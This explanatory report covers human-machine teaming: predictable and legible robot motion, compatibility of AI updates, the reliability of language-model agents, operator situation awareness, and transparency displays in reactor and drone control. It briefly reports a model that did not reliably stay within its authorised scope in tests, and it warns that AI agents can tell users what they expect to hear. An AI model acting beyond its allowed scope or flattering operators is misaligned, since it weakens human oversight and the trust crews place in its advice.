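An operator watching a drone may want to predict its path from its destination, or infer its destination from its path. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) formalises both inferences mathematically. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer expects given the goal, and *legible* if it lets the observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* explains that predictability depends on reasoning from goal to action and legibility on reasoning from action to goal.

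Both definitions assume that the observer expects the machine to be efficient. Each path has a cost, such as its length, and the most predictable path to a known goal is the cheapest one. To infer an unknown goal, she asks how big a detour the path so far would be if the machine were heading for each candidate:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

The detour for a given goal is the cost of the path so far, plus the cost of the lowest-cost path from there to the goal, minus the cost of the lowest-cost path from the start to the goal. A path is more legible when it gives the true goal a higher probability along the way, with early moments counting most.

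Suppose a drone could photograph either of two bridges, both four kilometres ahead, one a kilometre to the left and the other a kilometre to the right. Its goal is the right-hand bridge. Its operator at first considers both equally likely, and every 500 metres of detour on the way to a bridge makes that bridge seem about 2.7 times less likely to her.

If the drone flies straight to the right-hand bridge, then halfway there, switching to the left-hand bridge would mean a detour of only about 440 metres, so the operator can be 71 percent sure of the true goal. If the drone instead swings out to the right, so that it is 1.2 kilometres to the side after flying two kilometres forward, she can be 87 percent sure at that point. The swing adds about 220 metres to the whole flight.

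Here legibility and predictability conflict. An operator who doesn't know the drone's goal learns it sooner from the wide swing, but a colleague who chose the right-hand bridge herself expects a straight line and may wonder whether the drone is avoiding something. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

Exaggerating a robot's movements makes them more legible only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, had a program plan movements that departed from what observers would expect, within a set limit. In tests with people new to robots, legibility rose within the limit, but beyond it the movements became confusing and people lost confidence in their guesses. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tried both kinds of motion in a physical task shared by people and a robot, and found better performance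 and smoother collaboration.

These results come from robot movements with visible destinations. The method needs a short list of possible goals and an observer who can see the motion and judge what would be efficient. A reactor operator who sees a valve open has no trajectory to interpret, and even a drone operator usually watches a map. If the map shows which bridge the drone has chosen, the drone can fly straight there.

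### When an update breaks what operators have learned

Operators learn to predict a machine's behaviour by working with a particular version of it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 percent accurate instead of 95 percent, but makes its errors on elderly patients. She may now make worse decisions because she still trusts the system for those patients.

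Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose engineers test two versions of target-recognition software on the same 100 images.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
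| Old version right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 percent, but the new version fails on six of the 80 images that the old version got right, where an operator had learned to expect a correct answer. Compatibility is therefore 74 ÷ 80, or 0.925. If the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's, it would still get about 90 percent of those 80 images right, so 0.925 is only slightly higher than the expected score for an update that preserves none of the pattern the operator had learned.

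Some new errors hurt her more than others. If she had always checked images taken at dusk, and all six new errors are at dusk, the update breaks nothing she relied on. Bansal and colleagues call such an update *locally* compatible, meaning that the machine stays correct in the cases where this user trusts it. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each one trusts, so the general score is more practical.

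An online experiment tested how updating an AI affects the people who work with it. Paid participants judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned four cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so anyone who always accepted would earn nothing on average. Participants could instead have the answer worked out without error, but they earned nothing for doing so. They therefore made money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some teams received an updated Marvin that was right 85 percent of the time. Teams did better when the update introduced no new errors, but when it did, they scored lower than teams that kept the less accurate Marvin.

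This is good evidence that a more accurate machine can make a crew perform worse for a while. It is less clear how long the effect lasts, because performance stabilised again once people had learned the new pattern, and a longer game might have favoured the more accurate machine. The objects and their correct labels were also artificial, so participants had no relevant expertise to draw on.

Ordinary training does little to stop an updated model from making errors that the earlier version did not. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on data about reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, the first of each pair on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second always performed better overall, but its compatibility, the share of the first's correct cases that it also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

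Their remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the developer's software avoid new errors more strongly. On the three datasets, this reduced accuracy only slightly up to a point, after which each further reduction in new errors lowered accuracy more. The penalty applies only to cases the old version got right, because imitating the old version everywhere would also preserve its mistakes.

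### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, often by writing commands for other software. Its behaviour can vary with the wording of a request, what came earlier in the conversation, and the version of the model. Nobody wrote the rules that connect these inputs to its actions, so operators can't look them up.

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when the random element in its word choice is switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model one question 1,000 times under this setting and got 80 different answers. The server was processing requests in batches of varying size, which changed the rounding in its arithmetic, and these tiny differences sometimes changed which word the model chose. When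 they rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. Such repeatability helps an engineer reproduce a fault, but it doesn't help a pilot predict what the model will answer, or how the answer will change if she types "go lower" instead of "descend".

Context causes larger differences. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Scores averaged 39 percent lower when the instructions came in pieces, mainly because results varied much more between attempts at the same task. The study simulated the user with a program, and the models it tested are no longer the newest. But busy operators do give instructions in pieces, so tests that give the whole request at once may poorly predict how an agent will behave in a control room.

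Newer models are more capable, but not equally more predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) assessed 14 models on how consistent they were between runs, how well they coped with changed conditions, how predictably they failed and how serious their errors were. Reliability had improved only slightly while capability rose. A high success rate can hide poor reliability. An agent that handles a request correctly nine times in ten has only a 43 percent chance of getting through eight such requests without an error, assuming each attempt is independent.

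People may also misread the failures of a machine that seems intelligent. Cooke describes a 2021 experiment by Demir and colleagues with three-member drone crews. It was partly a *Wizard of Oz study*, in which a hidden person plays the machine. When a display lost its location data, the two participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed autonomous teammate misunderstood them, the only solution was to repeat the request until it complied, and many crews moved on without a photograph. Some participants assumed the mistake was their own because they thought the artificial intelligence ought to know the task better than they did. An operator who thinks this way will have trouble learning the machine's limits.

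Updates need a different test too. Bansal's score treats each case as right or wrong, but a language-model agent may get the same case right on only some attempts. Suppose it obeyed "hold at the river" in all ten trials before an update and in seven of ten afterwards. An engineer who tried the command once after the update would have a 70 percent chance of missing the change. Developers would have to repeat each case many times, in the words and sequences that operators use, and crews would need to know when the version changes.

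Language models may help the machine predict what the operator will do, which is the other half of mutual predictability. Older flight software could not interpret "can we get a bit closer?", but a language model can infer that the photographer will probably want a lower pass soon. That inference can still be wrong, so the machine should prepare for the pass but not change height until she asks.

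Designers can set explicit limits on the agent's own actions, like the policies that Klein and colleagues described. If ordinary software with fixed rules rejects any command that would take the drone below its minimum height, the pilot knows how low the drone can go even when she can't tell which way it will turn. Instructing the model to stay within bounds is a weaker safeguard, because the model may not comply. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The limits a crew depends on should therefore be enforced by software that the agent can't change or bypass.

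## Keeping operators aware of the situation

A minimum-height rule can keep a drone out of the trees while its pilot looks elsewhere, but it doesn't help her when the flight program has a fault it can't handle and she must take over. She then needs to know where the drone is, what the program has been doing and what has gone wrong, and she may have only seconds to find out. After an hour of idle watching, she may know very little of this.

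### How an operator falls out of the loop

In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost thrust over the Pacific. The autopilot held the aircraft level by steering against the uneven thrust. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the correction ended, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered it. NASA slides on the psychology of operators use the accident to illustrate complacency, the failure to monitor a usually reliable system. The crew had failed to monitor engine thrust.

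An operator usually loses track of a process gradually, well before she has to take over:

1. *She processes information less actively.* A pilot flying by hand compares readings, chooses a correction and sees its effect. When the autopilot makes the corrections, she only watches. People remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have merely seen, which psychologists call the generation effect.
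2. *She monitors less closely.* A machine that is nearly always right gives her little reason to check it, and other work takes up her attention.
3. *She gets poorer feedback.* If the controls no longer move or push back, she can't feel how hard the machine is working.
4. *She diagnoses the problem slowly when she takes over.* She first has to notice that something is wrong, then work out the state of the process, and only then can she choose what to do.

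Lost skill makes the last step worse, as Bainbridge warned, but it is a separate problem from lost awareness. Skill fades over months or years, while a pilot can lose track of her aircraft in minutes. Simulator practice helps her keep her skill, but she may still not know that an engine is losing power.

An operator can also be fully engaged and still misunderstand the machine. Endsley gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Its crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Keeping pilots busy would not prevent that mistake.

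### Freezing the simulation to test awareness

An operator's performance is a poor guide to what she knows, because she may do the right thing by luck, or understand the problem but have no time to fix it. Endsley therefore developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which tests awareness directly.

The experimenter first works out what the operator needs to know at each of the three levels of awareness. At a moment the operator can't predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions. A drone pilot might have to say how high the drone is (perception), whether it is inside its permitted height range (comprehension), and whether it will still be inside that range at the next waypoint (projection). The simulation then resumes, and the experimenter can mark each answer against the simulator's record of the true state.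 If the pilot gets the height right but the last question wrong, she can read her instruments but hasn't worked out how high the drone will be at the next waypoint.

Self-ratings are simpler. After the run, the pilot rates how well she understood the situation. Nobody has to interrupt her, and the method also works in a real aircraft. But a pilot who never noticed a second aircraft may still give herself the highest rating. Her rating mostly measures her confidence, so it can't replace a test of what she knows. It is still useful, because a confident operator is less likely to check.

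SAGAT has weaknesses too, because the freeze interrupts the work and the blank displays favour knowledge that people can recite from memory. A reactor operator with hundreds of readings may not remember a pressure but may know exactly where to find it. The researcher Shayne Loft distinguishes awareness that people can consciously report from awareness built into how they use their displays and work with colleagues. SAGAT is better suited to measuring the first kind.

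The National Academies cite a 2021 review in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance in military operations, aviation and other fields. Endsley invented the best-known measure of awareness, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but 47 studies is a substantial number. Jamieson and Skraaning think nobody has yet validated any measure of awareness well enough in reactors and similar plants.

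### A navigation aid that failed

In the classic 1995 experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, varied how much control the operator kept, and then made the system fail. Operators with low awareness were slower to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control operators had kept, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that its most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

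The experiment connects the first and last steps of the process described above. Its evidence is weakest on whether low awareness slows decisions, because the experimenters observed the two together but did not control awareness directly. Some people might be both less observant and slower to decide. The task was also a laboratory exercise, and the expert system applied fixed rules.

The result suggested automating less than is technically possible so that the operator stays involved. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber studied levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic control, using a task that kept changing as people worked on it. Endsley later counted this experiment among the few in which awareness rose at higher levels of automation, although it fell in most others. She also reported that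 heavy automation did more harm when the task needed continuous control, or when actions were queued up in advance.

### The lumberjack claim

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues generalized such findings into a prediction they called the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. They predicted that as a machine performs more of a task, performance improves and the operator's workload falls, as long as the machine works. When it fails, however, performance drops further than it would have with less automation, because the operator has lost awareness of the situation.

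A system might help a surgeon track where her instruments are inside a patient. A more automated version should make a normal operation faster, more accurate and less tiring. But if the system gave a wrong position, a surgeon who had relied on the more automated version would probably do worse than one who had been working out more of it for herself.

The main support for the prediction is a 2014 meta-analysis, a joint analysis of earlier studies, by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. It covered 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. Each study measured how well people did the automated task, and either their performance after an unexpected automation failure or their awareness before it. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but awareness and performance after failures got worse.

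If these results hold in a reactor, designers will have to choose between more capable procedure software and crews who respond better when that software fails. But Jamieson and Skraaning had pointed out that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex real-world settings.

### A stuck valve and eight reactor crews

Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the prediction with professionals. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full nuclear control-room simulator. Procedure software helped them to test the valves that relieve pressure in the plant. Each crew did the work once by hand and once with each of three increasing degrees of automation. The runs used four versions of a scenario with three phases:

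1. For about half an hour, the crew tested the system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves, the small valves that control the main relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The software could not go on to its next step, and the crew had to shut a separate block valve.
2. A disturbance elsewhere, such as a leak in the turbine hall, made the plant rely on the pressure relief system. With a relief valve stuck open, the crew had to shut the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid drop in temperature and a loss of coolant.
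3. The reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system and exposed the fault again.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, response times or how well the crews handled the fault. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for 30 percent of the variation in awareness scores. The lumberjack model predicts that awareness falls as automation increases.

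After each run, operators rated from 1 to 6 how important each of eight plant readings had been to what happened. The researchers used these ratings instead of SAGAT, counting how often the operators agreed with specialists about which readings had mattered. The operators also answered questions about whether they had felt out of the loop. These answers did follow the lumberjack pattern, with operators feeling less in touch when the software did more.

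### Did the experiment test the claim?

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that Jamieson and Skraaning had drawn much stronger conclusions than their experiment allowed. Their first point was that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant got stuck, but the procedure software never broke down or recommended a wrong step. Software that automates more of the work may well help a crew deal with a plant fault when the software itself keeps working.

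When Endsley returned to the dispute in 2024, she sided with the critics except on the stuck valve, which she thought was typical of many failures that operators of automated systems face. The valve did force the software to stop and the crew to take over. The experiment therefore covers automation that stops visibly, but not automation that keeps giving bad advice, where an operator who has lost track of the plant is less likely to notice the problem.

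The awareness score drew the heaviest criticism. Wickens and colleagues argued that the questionnaire measured whether operators knew that a reading was important, such as a valve's position, rather than whether they knew its current value, such as whether the valve was open. They also argued that the score partly reflected general knowledge of the plant. General knowledge alone can't easily explain the result, because the same crews, with the same training, worked at every degree of automation. But the software may have helped them see which readings mattered without helping them keep track of the values. The score could then rise while awareness of the plant's current state stayed the same or fell.

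Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking method, which scored whether operators looked at the displays that specialists considered important. In two studies, those scores had correlated with those from another questionnaire, given during freezes. This correlation supports the eye-tracking method more than the questionnaire that replaced it. Their complaint of a double standard was stronger, since the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures of awareness.

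The two sides also disagreed about the operators' own reports of feeling out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought these deserved more weight because the questions came closest to what the model is about. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the model predicts nothing about feelings, and that the crews might have been unused to the software or disliked it. Self-ratings have the same limits whichever side they favour, so these reports are relevant but not enough to vindicate the model.

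The experiment had only eight crews, and Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that it may have been too weak to detect some differences in performance. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no effect on response times or performance. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting a real effect of an assumed size, at 94 percent. The analysis makes a large effect unlikely in these scenarios, but it could have missed a smaller one.

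The last objection is the simplest and, I would say, the hardest to answer: the experiment had no measure of routine performance.

The lumberjack claim is about a trade-off between better routine work and worse failures. Jamieson and Skraaning said that their results bear on only one half of it.

In her 2024 critique, Endsley mainly argued that crews who had met one stuck valve would probably expect another, because every run contained one. She also argued that the crews had no competing tasks, and that a questionnaire at the end of a run tests what operators know after they have worked out the problem. Jamieson and Skraaning called the point about competing tasks plainly wrong, because the crews were watching for other deviations and dealing with several problems at once. They added that the block valve was far from an obvious solution. Some crews found it late, some tried less useful approaches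 and some never solved the problem. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but a crew can expect a stuck valve and still struggle to deal with it, so Endsley's main objection stands.

She also reexamined other studies that Jamieson and Skraaning had cited against the effect. One had six participants and another had three per condition, and both showed trends in the direction the model predicts. In a third, 20 air traffic controllers did better with a conflict-detection aid than without it when the aid worked, but tended to do worse when it was unreliable. None of the three trends for unreliable or highly automated conditions reached statistical significance, so they are weak evidence either for or against the model.

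Endsley also argued from accidents, classifying 58 percent of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents as involving operators who were out of the loop or had poor awareness. Experienced pilots clearly do lose track of automated aircraft. But the list leaves out flights on which crews of equally automated aircraft noticed the problem and recovered, so it can't show whether more automation makes such failures more likely.

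The dispute rests on different readings of the model. Endsley reads it as a statement about probabilities, with the risk also depending on the task, the display, training and competing work. Jamieson and Skraaning object that the model predicts the same pattern everywhere, and that its supporters should revise it if the pattern depends on so many other things. They have a good case against using it to predict how a particular control room will perform. But their experiment had no routine baseline and no misleading software, so it doesn't justify their claim that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems. A better test would give licensed crews procedure software that occasionally recommends a wrong step, and question them about the plant before they discover the error.

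### Awareness of the plant and awareness of the crew

Automation frees operators' attention, and its effect on their awareness depends partly on where that attention goes. Endsley suggests that awareness sometimes rises with automation because people have more time to take in information, until they have to spend that time on another task. Members of a crew can also spend the freed time on different parts of the plant and lose track of what the others are doing.

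Joe and colleagues distinguish awareness of the system from awareness of what teammates are thinking and doing. In the research they reviewed, people tended to assume that being aware of the system would also keep them aware of their teammates. Habit and reliance on standard procedures then led them to lose track of their colleagues and sometimes to skip required checks of each other's work. The National Academies define *team situation awareness* as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their job requires. By this definition, a crew can have poor awareness even if somebody in the room knows every important fact.

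The study of computerised emergency procedures that Joe and colleagues summarised shows both the gains and the losses. The full account in Roth and O'Hara's (2002) report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, is more mixed than the summary. In 1997 Roth and O'Hara watched and interviewed five crews from the Swiss nuclear plant at Beznau during their first week of simulator training with the new software.

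With paper procedures, the shift supervisor read out each step and asked the board operators, who work at the control panels, for the values he needed. The software now showed him those values and whether each step's conditions were met, but he still had to ask the board operators to carry out any action. Between requests, they watched a new alarm system and could correct certain failures without asking him first.

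Most board operators said their awareness had improved because they no longer spent their time reading out numbers. A couple said they had lost track of the overall situation and found it harder to follow the supervisor. Several crews felt less aware at the start of the week, but by the fourth day, after their supervisors had learned to keep them up to date, they felt as well informed as with paper. These are self-ratings, with the weaknesses described above, and Roth and O'Hara did not measure performance.

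The ratings could miss gaps in a supervisor's awareness, as one incident shows. During a simulated break in a steam line, the board operators saw an alarm and closed the valves that isolate the line. By the time the supervisor's software reached the step that checks for such a break, the readings were normal again. The crew had handled the fault correctly and each person's display was accurate, but nobody told the supervisor about the break. He was in charge of the response, yet he finished the scenario without knowing that its main event had happened. The shift engineer, who had been out of the room, worked it out from the alarm history and the panels.

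With the software, the supervisor's questions no longer kept the others informed, so telling them where he was in the procedure became a separate task he had to remember. One supervisor found a good way to do this during the week. He stopped reading out steps and instead told the crew what was wrong, how they would fix it and what they were trying to achieve at that moment.

### When the software was wrong

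Roth and O'Hara also saw procedure software give misleading advice three times, and the crews caught it each time. Wickens and colleagues had found that the later experiment included no such cases.

In one case, the crew had to cool the reactor at no more than 55 degrees an hour. The software calculated the average rate over the past hour, which was within the limit, and recommended cooling faster. The supervisor passed this on as an order. The board operators objected because they had been watching the recent trend, which was already above 60 degrees an hour. After a discussion, the crew overrode the software. According to the training instructor, other crews in the same situation had followed its recommendation.

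In another case, a failed sensor led the software to recommend an emergency procedure that the crew didn't need. The supervisor may have switched to it without realising, because a button that changed procedure had replaced the one he normally pressed for the next step. The shift engineer knew the alarm was false, but he didn't know the crew had changed procedure until the new procedure called for adding boron to the reactor, which the crew recognised as unnecessary.

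In two of the three cases, a crew member other than the supervisor spotted the error. The crew could do this because they were looking at different displays and heard about the action before carrying it out. Both conditions are necessary. If everyone had relied on the procedure software, they would all have seen the same wrong answer. If the supervisor could have acted from his own desk, the board operators would have had no order to question. Letting the software operate the valves therefore reduces the crew's work but also removes a check on errors.

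Three cases are too few to tell how often crews catch such errors, and the instructor's reports show that they sometimes miss them. The scenarios were also fairly simple, the software still had faults, and the operators were new to it. As operators get used to the software, they might notice something odd more quickly, or they might become less inclined to check.

### AI assistants as a further source of awareness

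An AI assistant gives the crew another member whose work they have to follow. The National Academies' 2022 review distinguishes awareness of the task, of teammates and of one's own limits, and applies all three to people and machines. Operators would need to know what the AI system is working on, how confident it is, whether its data are valid and what it will do next. If tasks can move between people and machines during the work, operators also have to keep track of who is doing what. A person and an AI system draw on different sources and interpret them differently, so they can easily assess the same event differently.

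For some fast operations, such as cyber defence, the committee doesn't expect anyone to step in before an error occurs. The operator can only switch the system off or change how it behaves from then on. She would need to notice that the system's performance is getting worse over many actions, which is a different skill from catching a single bad action.

In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) update these ideas for agents built on language models. They add to the older theory of team awareness that members need clearly defined roles and must be able to change roles when the situation changes. These two conditions are in tension because a crew whose roles keep changing has more to keep track of. The paper is a review and research agenda, so it offers questions to test rather than evidence that AI assistants improve or reduce awareness.

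Lou and colleagues also warn that AI agents can tell users what they expect to hear. In the cooling case at Beznau, the board operators were useful because they disagreed. An assistant that went along with the supervisor's reading of the plant would only appear to offer a second opinion.

An assistant that summarises forty alarms in two sentences could free an operator's attention, as the Beznau software did for the board operators. It could also leave her less aware of the situation because, like the navigators in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, she would not have worked out the answer herself. Researchers could test this by freezing the simulation, hiding the summary and asking her about a valve that the assistant had left out.

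## Showing operators what the machine is doing

An operator who reads a two-sentence summary of forty alarms may also need to know which alarms the assistant used, which it left out, and why. *Transparency* is design that shows operators a machine's goals, activity, reasons, limits or expected results. Designers use it to give machines the observability that Christoffersen and Woods asked for.

Engineers also use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. They call a remote-controlled arm transparent if its operator can forget it is there and feel as though she were handling the object herself. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of the field, distinguishes this "seeing-through" from "seeing-into", which the supervisor of an automated system needs.

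### Three levels of information

The best-known model of what to show comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, took Endsley's three levels of awareness and worked out what an operator would need to see about a machine at each one:

1. *What it is doing:* its goal, its current state, and the actions it is taking or proposing.
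2. *Why:* its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
3. *What it expects to happen:* the predicted result, the chance of success, and how uncertain the prediction is.

Suppose planning software manages two drones, and the operator wants a picture of a bridge after dark. Her display could combine several graphics that Chen and colleagues collected from other designers.

At the first level, a dashed line on the map runs from drone B to the bridge, and will turn solid if the operator approves the plan. B's height, speed and fuel appear beside it. She can see that the software recommends sending B, but drone A is closer, so the choice looks like a mistake.

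The second level adds the reasons. Drones that would arrive sooner have larger icons, and drones whose equipment suits the task less well have fainter ones. A would arrive quickly but has no night camera, so its icon is large but faint. A block of 20 squares represents B's fuel. Earlier tasks will use nine and the bridge six, which leaves five. B must keep four in reserve, marked by a red line, so the plan is acceptable.

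At the third level she sees B's expected arrival time and a band around its route that widens where the forecast is less certain. The weather report appears in red because it is five hours old. According to a note, a strong headwind would use two more squares of fuel, leaving three, which is below the reserve. She has just heard another pilot complain about the wind, so she asks for a new report before she approves.

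Neither the software nor the operator could have caught this problem alone. The software had the fuel calculation, but its weather data was old. The operator knew about the wind but didn't know that the plan depended on it.

Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues thought a display could use their own levels separately. An operator with only seconds to decide might need the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons. The researchers also didn't expect transparency always to increase trust, since a display that shows an agent is unreliable should reduce it. They wanted operators to accept good proposals and reject bad ones.

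### Choosing between plans

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). College students sent unmanned vehicles on missions, and a simulated agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each student worked with the model's first level alone, with the first two levels, and with all three. Stowers and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a changed display and with uncertainty as a separate final step. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports their results alongside Mercado's.

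Two newer experiments used similar tasks with conventional decision aids. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) compared low with high transparency. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated extra information about the options from a recommendation to choose one of them. Earlier studies had tended to combine the two.

| Effect of showing more | Accuracy | Workload | Response time |
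| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercado and colleagues | Higher | No increase | No increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | Higher | No increase | Slower |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Higher | Lower | Faster when correct |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Higher only alongside a recommendation | Lower | Faster |

Accuracy improves fairly consistently, but the effect on speed varies. Stowers and colleagues moved much of the information into a separate area below the map, mostly as text and a sliding scale. Participants probably took longer to read it in this form, though the added uncertainty information could also have slowed them.

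Gegoff and colleagues predicted that extra information would help most when participants had no recommendation. Without one, participants seemed to examine the information more closely, but this did not make their decisions more accurate. One reason may be that people find it easier to check an answer against the facts than to work one out from them. If so, withholding recommendations to make operators think for themselves could give them more work without improving their decisions.

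The 2018 paper also describes an experiment in which operators had no plan to approve. Participants used a display to monitor a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad, while also watching for threats. They answered questions like those in Endsley's freeze method. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only the first two. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload was the same with every display. The effect on understanding was modest, explaining about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Other squad-robot experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues found no effect on awareness.

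Their review covers 17 experiments published before January 2021. The trend favours transparency, most clearly where people evaluate an agent's proposals or supervise it and can step in. But 12 of the experiments used non-specialist participants, and only four used specialists in the work. All 17 compared less information with more, so it is hard to tell from them whether an operator could skip the reasons and look only at the expected outcome, as Chen and colleagues suggested.

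Later work has involved more professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an automatic collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected awareness and performance but not workload.

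### Reactor crews and hidden automation

Research on this question in nuclear control rooms predates the Army's model. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Licensed operators in a full-scale simulator dealt with two types of automation malfunction. One interface gave them explicit graphical and spoken feedback about what the automation was doing, while the other left them to infer it.

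In the first experiment, the explicit feedback had no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but the result pointed to specific changes that the interface needed. In the second experiment, there was a clear effect. Showing the automation's activity was not enough by itself, and the design details seem to have mattered.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three simulator experiments with licensed crews. The first two closely resemble the pair from 2002 and may use the same data, so it is safer not to count them as independent support.

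These two experiments studied automation that acts on individual parts of a plant. A controller holds a temperature steady, and an interlock blocks an action that would be dangerous at that moment. These devices can easily mislead an operator who doesn't know they are active. If an interlock is holding a valve shut, for example, she may order the valve to open, see nothing happen, and start looking for a fault in the valve.

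In the transparent version, graphics next to each component showed what the automation was doing to it. Separate displays gave details of controllers and automatic programs, and spoken messages announced their activity. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, this level of transparency led to faster responses to disturbances. Crews also noticed more deviations in the process, achieved more of their goals and reported lower workload. They rated their own awareness higher only in the second experiment, and only when the messages gave the cause of a failure as well as the equipment that had failed. This fits Chen's distinction between what the machine is doing and why, although self-ratings are weak evidence of what operators know.

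In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole procedure for starting the reactor from cold, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when something interrupted the procedure. Extra displays showed the current step, what the agent had done and would do next, and any alerts. Crews with these displays achieved no more of their goals than crews without them, and did not differ in awareness or workload. They also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked plant information less often.

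### Why the benefit disappeared

Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to agents. The results justify that caution, but they don't show that the agent caused the difference, because much else had also changed.

The location of the information may have mattered. The graphics in the first two experiments sat beside the valve or pump they described, so an operator checking the automation also saw the equipment. The agent had its own displays, and reading them took time away from watching the plant. This would explain why the crews with more information caught fewer deviations. Crews without the agent's displays had to work out what it was doing from pressures, temperatures and levels, which kept them watching the process.

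The operators' role had also changed. In the earlier experiments they ran the plant themselves, so they could immediately use what they learned about an interlock. During the start-up they mostly watched, and could follow the agent's steps closely without having to make any decisions. Van de Merwe and colleagues also describe different measures of awareness, with self-ratings in the first two experiments and a measure of how well operators followed the process in the third.

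*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes a 2009 start-up study that appears to be this third experiment. The study also varied the number of reactor units the crews had to staff, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. The operators had no experience with automation that controlled an entire plant. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for periods when operators were out of the loop, but did not find the performance losses they had expected. If the crews were already keeping up with the plant, there was little for the extra displays to improve.

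A fairer comparison would keep the agent and the procedure the same and change only where the information appears. One group would see the agent's next action on the plant diagram, beside the valve it is about to open, and the other would see it on a separate screen. If only the first group improved, the problem would be the layout rather than the principle.

### Reasons that reassure without helping

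Reading a display takes attention, even when the display is accurate. In one squad-robot experiment covered by the 2022 review, participants looked longer at the display as the experimenters added symbols. Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload, but a few seconds of reading would matter more in a control room full of alarms than in a quiet laboratory.

Combining information into fewer graphics can save operators' attention, but combining too much can make a graphic hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in one symbol. They noted that it had too many combinations to remember quickly, and that two combinations might differ in only one small detail.

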